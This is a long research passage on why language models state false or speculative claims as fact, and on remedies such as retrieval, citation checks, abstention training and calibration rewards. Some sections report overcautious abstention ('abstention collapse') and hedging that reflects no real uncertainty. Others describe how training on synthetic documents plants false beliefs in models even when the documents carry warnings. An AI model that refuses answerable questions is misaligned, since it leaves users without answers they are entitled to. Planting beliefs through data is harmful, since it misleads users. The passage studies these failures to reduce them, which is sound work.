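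To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families on data sets in which they controlled how many facts appeared exactly once. The two tasks were to propose chemical formulas with given properties and to propose changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once consistently made more discoveries, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

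The result supports the idea that once-seen facts make a model more likely to go beyond its training text. Removing such facts to reduce hallucination could therefore make a model worse at proposing new ideas. But formulas and DNA sequences are much easier to check than an explanation of why a material superconducts, so the experiment doesn't show that the relationship holds for open-ended scientific questions. The theory also counts a false candidate as a hallucination regardless of how the model presented it. An incorrect formula offered as a conjecture does far less harm to a reader than the same formula reported as a finding.

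## Why training can lose the label on a claim

Rewards for guessing help explain why a model invents a birthday, but not why it presents a conjecture from a real paper as a finding. In the second case, training can be where the model kept the claim but lost its label, the words that told readers how far to trust it. A model usually treats a story as false when its prompt includes the text "the story below is false" with the story, but training the same model on the same text can lead it to answer questions as though the story were true. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Negation Neglect* (May 2026) and named it in the title.

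### The same warning in a prompt and in training

A warning in a prompt can affect every token of the answer because the model continues from that text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it. Training on a document adjusts the weights to make the document more probable, but the document itself isn't kept. The model retains a warning in the document only if those adjustments happen to encode it.

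There is a similar difference when false facts are presented without a warning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested how well false beliefs survive when a user pushes back over several turns. Models fine-tuned on documents asserting a false fact held to it more firmly than a model given the fact only in its prompt.

Mayne and colleagues found that a model still accepted some false claims even when the warnings were in its prompt. The puzzle is therefore why warnings work so much better in a prompt than in training data.

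### Six false stories and fifty questions about each

Mayne and colleagues invented six claims, including that the pop singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. Another was that Brennan Holloway, a fictional person, works as a dentist. Models already contain information that contradicts the first two claims, but they have none about Holloway.

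For each claim, a language model wrote thousands of varied documents, such as newspaper columns and Reddit threads, that took the claim for granted. The researchers then put several sentences of warning before and after each document. One warning calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stricter version, they also added reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

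The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four types, including open-ended questions, sentences with a gap to fill, and questions that tested whether the claim affected the model's reasoning. A French press report, *Les grands modèles de langage continuent de croire à des affirmations fausses* ("Large language models continue to believe false claims"), describes a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds and asks who would win a race against Sheeran. The trained models answered that Sheeran would win by a wide margin. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treats the claim as true, so "belief" here refers only to how the model answers.

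The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model. The table gives its average belief rates over the six claims.

| Condition | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, placed in the prompt | 15.3 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on documents that also give the correct fact | 39.9 |

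Training without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and training with them raised it by 86.1, so the warnings prevented about 4% of the increase. The reminders around every sentence hardly helped. Stating the correct fact, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, prevented a little over half of the increase. It worked least well for the more plausible claims.

The effect also appeared in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All of these came out before May 2026, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave the same way.

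Slocum, Minder and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They began every document with a sentence warning that someone had added the document to the training data to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the implanted belief only when the falsehood was egregious. Making the warnings more prominent did not help, but the model did not adopt the belief if the training presented it as role-play.

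### Fiction, unreliable sources and a 3% chance

On the smaller Qwen3.5 model, Mayne and colleagues tested four kinds of label other than a warning that a story is false. These included labels that presented a document as fiction, attributed it to an unreliable source such as a discredited conspiracy website, or gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. They placed the labels either around the whole document or around each sentence about the claim. The belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case.

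The 3% label is the most relevant to science because it expresses doubt without denying the claim. The models answered as if the event had happened, whereas a model that had learned the label together with the claim would answer that it almost certainly had not.

### Why "did not win" works better than a warning

The result changed when the researchers wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth and denied it inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". The belief rates were 0% and 7% for the two claims they tested this way.

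A likely reason is that the two kinds of document train the model to predict different text. When the warnings are separate, the model still has to predict "won the gold medal" in thousands of different sentences, and every correct prediction strengthens the link between Sheeran and the medal. It can also learn to write the warnings without connecting them to what it says about Sheeran elsewhere. When every sentence reads "did not win", the model can predict the text well only by learning the denial.

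The 7% was for Holloway. In open-ended answers, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it often wrote "dentist" when it had to complete a sentence about him. Thousands of sentences saying that a man is not a dentist still associate his name with the profession. When Mayne and colleagues stopped rewarding the model during training for predicting words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

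However, the documents differed in more than where the denial appeared. One set told a detailed story as though it were true, and the other discussed a myth, so the coherence of the whole text may have contributed to the result. A better-controlled comparison would change only the sentences that state the claim.

Some models also have trouble with negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested statements such as "[City] is not in [country]". It used a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using a pattern in the model's internal activity. In the pretrained versions of two model families, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the pattern reflected whether the city was in the country, regardless of the "not". After the first stage of post-training, the same probe separated the negated statements correctly. The pretrained Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models already classified them perfectly.

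### Two ways to fit the same documents

To look for the cause, Mayne and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the documents without adopting the claim. As in pretraining, the loss is the average penalty per token, and the penalty is larger when the model gives a token a lower probability. A model can reduce this loss either by treating the story as true everywhere or by learning to tell it in documents that carry a warning and deny it when a user asks.

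The researchers first trained the smaller Qwen3.5 model to deny a claim while learning to predict documents that contained it. The claim was that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, and the documents had reminders around every relevant sentence. The model also trained on answers to 150 open-ended questions in which its original version had denied the eruption or not mentioned it. The loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, exactly as low as without the 150 questions. A model can therefore predict the documents equally well while denying the claim.

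The researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, and the belief rate rose quickly. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an inductive bias (a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others) towards representing claims as true. This describes the result more than it explains it, and they leave the origin of the bias to future work. But the equal losses rule out the explanation that the model adopts the claim because doing so predicts the documents better.

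Training may also lose the warning because it makes up only a small share of the text. Penman (2026) raises this possibility in *Epistemic Goggles* but does not test it. It can't be the whole explanation, since the reminders around every sentence made up a much larger share of the text and hardly reduced belief.

A better clue comes from a technique that uses a label to limit what a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* describes training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but continued to answer in English. The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

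The essay *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* notes that this success seems to conflict with Negation Neglect, since both involve labeling the training text. The content of the label might explain the difference. "You always speak in Spanish" lets the model predict what follows, whereas "the document below is false" doesn't mention Sheeran or a medal, so his victory is as surprising as it would be without the warning.

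Mayne and colleagues ran a short experiment, which they left out of the paper, that fits this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to produce the full document as its reply. The model did not adopt the false belief at all, presumably because it could predict the claim from the user's message without storing it.

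### What follows for scientific hypotheses

Mayne and colleagues tested fabrications, not scientific hypotheses, so extending their results to hypotheses is an inference. They always put their labels for doubt outside the sentence that made the claim. Scientists often hedge within the sentence, as in "the neutrino may have come from an exploding black hole". Here "may" is inside the sentence, like "not" in "did not win", which suggests that training is more likely to preserve it than a separate caveat. But unlike "may", "not" contradicts the claim, so the fact that training preserved "not" is weak evidence that it would preserve "may".

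Many papers contain both arrangements. An abstract might say that a black-hole explosion "could" explain the neutrino, and the next ten pages might calculate what "the explosion" emitted without repeating the "could". A human reader remembers that the explosion is hypothetical. If Negation Neglect applies to such papers, a model trained on them may learn the ten pages as a description of a real event.

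Hypotheses could be harder for models than the fabricated claims, for two reasons. First, most of the fabricated claims contradicted what the model had already learned, and corrections worked less well on the more plausible ones. A good hypothesis is plausible by design, and often nothing in the earlier training text contradicts it. Second, the correct fact can't help with an open question, because nobody knows it yet. But influential hypotheses attract reviews and criticism that discuss their status directly, which the fabricated claims lacked.

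The effect can't explain every case of a model presenting speculation as consensus. The superconductivity systems had many of the relevant papers available when they answered, and the first chatbots to endorse bixonimania had probably found it on the web. In both cases, the model could have made the mistake while reading those sources rather than during training.

### Whether the result carries over to pretraining

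The main objection to applying these results to ordinary models is that the fine-tuning was unusual. Each model trained on thousands of documents about a single claim, whereas pretraining text covers a vast range of subjects and usually includes other material about the same subject. Pretraining must preserve some labels, since models correctly describe Hogwarts as fictional.

The Hogwarts example is less decisive than it looks, because many documents state directly that Harry Potter is a character in a series of novels. Such statements are much closer to a denial inside the claim than to a warning attached to a story. Mayne's team also recalls an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the most implausible claims stayed near zero. A model that loses a label from one document may therefore learn it from others,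 which is more likely for a famous novel than for a conjecture that appears in only three specialist papers.

Repetition also matters. Vladimir Ivanov, commenting on the paper, points out that the documents with repeated reminders had a weaker effect after fewer training steps. He also expects replications to find somewhat smaller effects, as often happens with a first result. When the researchers put warnings on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, the warnings prevented some, but not all, of the bad behaviour.

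The most thorough follow-up, from July 2026, is by Penman, an independent researcher who used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran and Holloway claims, he mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, but this was not enough to restore the label. The warnings did not help on average, since the figure was about 15% without them, but the results for Holloway varied too much to show that the warnings made things worse.

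Penman then tried to attach the label without writing it in the documents. Each training step computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's numbers. He trained a helper network, called Goggles, to edit the gradients so that the model would answer like a copy that treated the documents as fictional. On claims absent from the helper's training, the model treated the content as false in 76% to 94% of answers, averaging 88%. The 91% in the paper's abstract apparently also includes a second version, which taught the model to attribute the documents to a safety test.

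This shows that a small model can store a claim together with its status, so the usual failure comes from how training works, not a lack of capacity. But the method requires someone to decide which documents are fictional before training begins. A scientific paper that reports a measurement in one paragraph and speculates in the next would need separate labels for those passages, but Penman labeled whole documents. A simpler method trained the model to imitate answers from a copy that had read the label, and it did at least as well on the Sheeran and Holloway claims. But it requires new questions for every subject, which would be expensive for a large collection.

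Both teams trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model frozen. Mayne and colleagues found that allowing larger changes of this kind made little difference, but neither team trained a model from scratch. No one seems to have published an experiment at the scale of pretraining.

Retracted papers might provide a natural test, because publishers often add a retraction notice to an otherwise unchanged article. In rough early checks, Mayne's team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, even though it mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper. Negation Neglect would produce these answers, but so would copies of the paper from before the retraction, which the training text may also have contained.

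### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to tell sources apart, so they need not learn as much from a conspiracy site as from an encyclopaedia. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about those people. Separate "definitions" matched each string to a person, and each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the other never did.

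In a second stage, the model trained only on correct definitions of new strings. It then answered questions about those strings better when their definitions carried the tag that had been reliable earlier, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models.

Paying attention to the tags helped the model predict text, because thousands of questions and answers in the training data agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other. Heeding the warnings about Sheeran in Negation Neglect gave no comparable benefit, so the two results need not conflict. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have met too few documents with such warnings to learn how to treat them. As a remedy, they tried training on labelled falsehoods about many subjects on a small scale, with mixed or negative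 results.

Although the tags were always accurate, the model only partly learned to rely on them. In the first stage, it also absorbed some of the false definitions, even though this made its answers slightly worse. A more direct test asked the model for the name behind a string. It did better when the definition had a completely new tag than when it had the reliable one, and the researchers can't explain why.

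Signs of reliability in real documents are less explicit. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted each other. The models, especially large ones, favoured formal texts with few spelling mistakes, apparently because claims in such texts usually agree with most of the other text. When the researchers changed which features went with the majority view, the models' preferences changed too.

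Such a preference helps in choosing between an encyclopaedia and a careless forum post. It helps much less in separating an established result from a hypothesis, because journals publish both in the same formal style. If style does affect what a model learns, a well-written speculative paper would get the same advantage as a well-supported one.

Developers could instead state the source of each document in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text. The models learned more from the same amount of data, and users could later steer an answer by putting a suitable address in the prompt. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a page's educational quality or topic did not noticeably change how fast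 the model learned.

A page's address may work better than a quality score because it predicts much more about the text that follows, including its subject, style and format. The label "unconfirmed" might do no better than a quality score. But these results concern how fast a model learns and how well it does on general tests, so they don't show whether a label stops the model from learning an unreliable page's claim as fact.

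Source labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, where the researchers knew exactly what each label revealed. Models trained with labels became worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. Users rarely state a source when they ask a question, so a model that relies on labels in training may have trouble without them. To test this for scientific claims, researchers could train a model on reliable and unreliable pages that make conflicting claims, with each page labeled by its web address, and then ask about the claims without giving an address.

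## Reducing confident errors and mislabelled hypotheses

Users can choose which documents a model reads, how to word a request, and whether to have the answer checked. Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, have the same options and can automate them. Only developers can retrain the model. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on questions with known answers, so the evidence is much better for confident errors than for mislabelled hypotheses.

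### Retrieval from chosen sources

A model given the right document can copy the answer instead of guessing, which removes most errors on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the benchmark is wrong.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test of 950 conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it, the best result in the test. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that its questions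 cover time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader would have to open the paper to notice the error. The researchers chose obscure topics on purpose, so 30% is not the rate for everyday questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 may well do better.

Widely used products have the same weakness. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical topics. An automatic checker compared 12,175 statements with the pages they cited and found support for 47.1% of them. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. So only about a third of these 17,171 statements had a citation that supported them. An unsupported statement can still be true, and the checker makes mistakes, but readers would often be wrong to trust a sentence because it has a link.

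Deep research agents search many times and then write a long report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared their conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Depending on the agent and the test conditions, between 55% and 75% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Longer answers are more likely to fail this measure because a single error is enough to count. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported, compared with 97.5% for the worst system tested.

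Restricting the search to better sources can help. infoDOCKET's *research paper synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026) reports that OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, and that its small model, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 6.1% on a set of expert-written questions. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than human experts' answers around 50% to 70% of the time, although its developers warn that such systems can't fully automate literature synthesis. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's assistants, but it does suggest that searching good sources can make up for a model's smaller size.

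Retrieval can also make a model more willing to answer without making it more reliable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. With retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's share of right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its share of wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. It abstained less often, and the documents were not always good enough for it to answer correctly.

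The second failure is confusing hypotheses with established facts. In Guo and colleagues' test, a system with a chosen library gave the most balanced answers about cuprates. Excluding popular articles removes one source of exaggeration, but it doesn't remove speculation from journals, where researchers publish their hypotheses.

### Asking for the status and the evidence

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends asking the model to distinguish established findings from speculative claims and to identify where its knowledge is incomplete or out of date. These requests are easy to add to a prompt, but experiments with related instructions have mostly been disappointing.

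One such instruction asks the model for its evidence. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged 17 hypotheses about causes in medicine and had to support each verdict with papers and exact quotations. They got between 9 and 14 verdicts right, where tossing a coin would average 8.5, but 17 hypotheses are too few for this to show much. The share of cited papers that were valid ranged from 11% for Qwen to 58% for Gemini Pro. GPT-4o gave correct quotations 41% of the time, and the other models between 0% and 4%. A user who asks for a quotation will therefore usually get one, but can't tell from the quotation alone whether it appears in the paper.

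Another instruction tells the model that mistakes are expensive. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models on simple maths problems with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point for a right one and 0 for abstaining. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions and never abstains would average

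$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1$$

points per question, so it would do far better by refusing everything. Kalai and colleagues found much the same on factual questions, where stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough.

Some instructions meant to reduce errors increase them instead. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models' summaries overgeneralised more when the prompt asked for accuracy, and Naboulsi found that asking for references led models to invent more of them.

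A narrower request might work better, such as asking the model who proposed each claim, what they measured, and whether anyone has repeated the measurement. The answers would give the reader something to check, which the word "established" alone does not. This is a guess, and it would need the same kind of test as the others.

### A second pass over the claims

A deployer can have a program check each claim in a finished answer, instead of asking for a more careful answer. Fan and colleagues built such a program to grade their test. In their program, a model splits the answer into claims and runs up to five rounds of searches for each one. It then reads the relevant pages, including whole PDFs, and decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

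To test the program, two graduate students checked about 120 claims by hand, which took around ten hours. The program's judgements matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on the second question 92.5% of the time, which is only slightly higher. An older method that reads only search engine snippets matched their judgements 81.8% of the time. Still, at 87.9% agreement, the program would misjudge three or four claims in an answer with thirty. The searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, plus the cost of running the model.

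Checking only whether a link works is much easier. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that ten systems cited had probably never existed, because they were dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of them. Overall, the rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the simpler search assistants.

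Three models then received a tool that tests each web address, so they could replace bad ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The status of 10% to 20% of addresses remained unclear, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs, but nearly nine out of ten in a sample of these were fine.

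The tool helped a weaker model much less. After using it, 7.5% of the links from GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, were still dead. The model called the tool and then proposed the same bad addresses again, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. A working link also doesn't mean the page supports the claim, so this check would have passed the false statement about SimpleQA.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search made models better at finding and correcting errors in text. Strong models improved only a little, presumably because they already knew most of the facts. Weaker models improved more but could still do worse than strong models without search.

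A second pass that checks the answer against its source could catch some mislabelled hypotheses. If the paper reads "could have come from" and the answer reads "came from", a strict checker with the full text should reject the claim. But it would accept the claim if the paper itself drops the "could" a few pages later, or if the source is a news article that has already dropped it. This is because the checker tests only whether the source contains the claim, not whether the evidence establishes it.

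### Training a model to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain. In a method called R-Tuning, they find questions the model can't answer, relabel them with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the resulting data. Wei and colleagues used a version that asked each question 256 times and relabelled it if every answer was wrong.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards within that group. If all the answers are wrong except one "I don't know", the abstention scores best and becomes more likely. If one answer is right, that answer scores best, and abstaining becomes less likely relative to it. Under a simpler reward that gives −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers, the model soon stops abstaining.

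The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval, averaged over the four question sets. The last two columns follow from the other two.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Definite answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 16 | 73 |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 1 | 71 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 79 | 54 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 69 | 41 |

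R-Tuning cut wrong answers by about four-fifths but also lost more than half of the right ones, so the model was refusing many questions it could have answered. R-Tuning would rank first if only the share of wrong answers were reported. TruthRL made nearly as few mistakes and gave almost twice as many right answers, though its accuracy was ten points lower than that of the model trained only to be right. Of the answers TruthRL did give, 41% were wrong. With retrieved documents, it improved on both measures, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raising its right ones from 37.7% to 44.4%.

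*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found for several models that the size of the rewards determines how cautious the model becomes. A developer has to choose one setting for everyone, but a doctor and a quiz player want different levels of caution. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user supplies a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and the reward for abstaining is $2t-1$. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$.

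Fixed rewards can also lead a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports "abstention collapse" during training under the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards that TruthRL uses. A plausible explanation is that a model that is mostly wrong at first learns that abstaining is safer, and then rarely produces the right answers that would teach it otherwise. TruthRL did not collapse with the same rewards, so the outcome must also depend on the model, the questions or other training details. KARL proposes tying the reward to what the model knows.

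*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compared ways of training Qwen3-8B to hallucinate less in long answers. Fine-tuning the model on its more factual answers reduced hallucination by only 1 point, while training it to prefer those answers over less factual ones reduced it by 8.5 points. Reinforcement learning worked best when the reward checked answers against retrieved documents, but a reward for general quality, as judged by another model, increased hallucination.

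The discussion so far concerns confident errors. For open scientific questions, abstaining is often the wrong response. If a user asks whether black holes emit radiation, the model should say that most physicists expect they do but nobody has observed it, rather than answer "I don't know."

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that is 60% sure has to either answer or refuse when the only choices are an answer and "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let it answer and state the 60%. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and give a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

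$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second is the squared error behind the Brier score.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, it earns $1-0.01=0.99$ when right and $-0.81$ when wrong, which averages

$$0.6\times 0.99-0.4\times 0.81=0.27$$

If it states 60%, it earns $1-0.16=0.84$ when right and $-0.36$ when wrong, which averages

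$$0.6\times 0.84-0.4\times 0.36=0.36$$

Understating is penalised in the same way, so stating 30% also earns 0.27. In general, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

on average. The second part disappears when $q=p$, so honesty pays. What remains is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. If the reward were only $-(q-y)^2$, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. Under RLCR that strategy scores 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

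The choice of squared error matters too. Suppose the developers replaced it with the logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The honest 60% answer would then earn $0.6-0.673=-0.073$ on average, less than the 0 that the deliberately wrong one would still earn. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any suitable bounded penalty, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

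They trained Qwen2.5-7B once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and once on maths. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions to give the model good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, RLCR |
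|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Three maths sets | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5 | 50.9 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the calibration error fell by almost half in the last row and by more than half in all the others. The AUROC figures matter more, because merely lowering every percentage would not have improved them. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones after ordinary training, and modestly better after RLCR. But even with RLCR, it was off by more than 20 points on average on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

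The extra analysis makes answers longer, at 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92. Leaving it out after training cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without training it to do so, reduced the error only to 0.34.

### Newer confidence rewards

RLCR can only reinforce confidence percentages that the model states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before this training. The paper shows mathematically that RLCR pushes a model towards or away from a percentage in proportion to how often the model states it. A model that states "40%" once in a hundred answers therefore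 hardly learns when 40% would be right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, so the model learns how hard the question is, and the lower target for wrong answers teaches it to be less confident in them. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target, and the model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

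Adding CalibSFT improved all five confidence-reward methods compared. With RLCR, it reduced the calibration error from 14 to 9 points on maths and from 31 to 18 points on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT also helped when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which is closer than a percentage to what readers see. In that format, however, the error on maths fell only from about 18 points to 16.

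Researchers disagree about whether confidence rewards make a model less accurate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that these rewards do reduce accuracy. They show that when a model is overconfident, the change that would most improve its accuracy partly works against the change that would most improve its calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the confidence, so that neither reward interferes with the other.

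In experiments with Qwen3-8B, RLCR averaged 56.5% on five maths tests and ordinary training averaged 60.4%. But the ordinary model's accuracy was 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of the gap apparently came from that requirement. The rest came from the two hardest tests, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 edition, RLCR scored 32.8% against 40.0%, a difference of about two problems. RLCR was ahead on the other three tests. Its drop from 32.0% to 26.7% on one programming test is harder to dismiss.

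Wang and colleagues used the same model and training questions and found no such loss. On maths, RLCR was right 65.3% of the time, DCPO 64.7% and ordinary training 64.2%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to be small and to depend on the task. DCPO's better calibration on maths did not carry over to general questions either, where its calibration error was 32 points, about the same as RLCR's. Calibration learned on one kind of question only partly transfers to others, which is a more serious problem than the loss of accuracy. All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The companies that make larger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so outsiders can't tell whether they already use something similar.

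### Hedging everything and false balance

An overconfident model can also reduce its calibration error just by lowering its confidence on every question. This happened when Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT without reinforcement learning. On general questions, the calibration error fell from 47 to 25 points, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's confidence percentages became slightly less useful for choosing which answers to check.

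A model's hedges can also fail to match its uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that expressions of hesitancy reflecting no real uncertainty were about twice as dense in texts by language models as in texts by human experts or non-experts. Sadi and colleagues found that models hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers to short questions. Both results can hold because models can hedge the wrong claims. Readers need hedges only on the doubtful ones. An answer that begins every paragraph with "research suggests" gives them no more guidance than one that never hedges, and it takes longer to read.

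On scientific questions, an overly cautious model may present a fringe view as the equal of a settled one. Most factual tests miss this error because they require a single answer and don't score how the model describes the alternatives. A confidence reward would penalise the error if the training questions covered it. Under RLCR, stating 50% confidence in a claim that is 99% certain earns 0.74 on average, compared with 0.98 for stating 99%. In a test of status, the error would appear as refuted or established claims labelled as contested.

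False balance can also vary between users of the same model. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models to evaluate ethnonationalist pseudo-science at four points between October 2025 and February 2026, through the web interfaces and through the API, which software developers use. They conclude that a model's stance depended on the system prompt (hidden instructions from the deployer), the safety filters, the interface and unannounced updates. A remedy that works through the API may therefore not work in the web interface. All the models did about equally well on control questions about basic evolutionary theory and long-refuted Lamarckian claims, so a test that contains only famous refuted ideas would miss the problem.

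### Whether anything improves the labelling of hypotheses

No published experiment appears to have shown that any of these methods makes a model better at presenting hypotheses as hypotheses. Improved calibration on factual questions is well documented, but it is not evidence of this.

The closest results have different limitations. Guo and colleagues did not separate the effect of the curated library from that of the instructions. Penman's gradient editing preserved the label "fictional" on documents, but someone had already sorted them. Mayne and colleagues' method of putting a denial inside the claim applies to falsehoods, whereas a hypothesis may be true. The medical hypotheses test measured how well models judge a claim, but did not include a method for improving their judgment.

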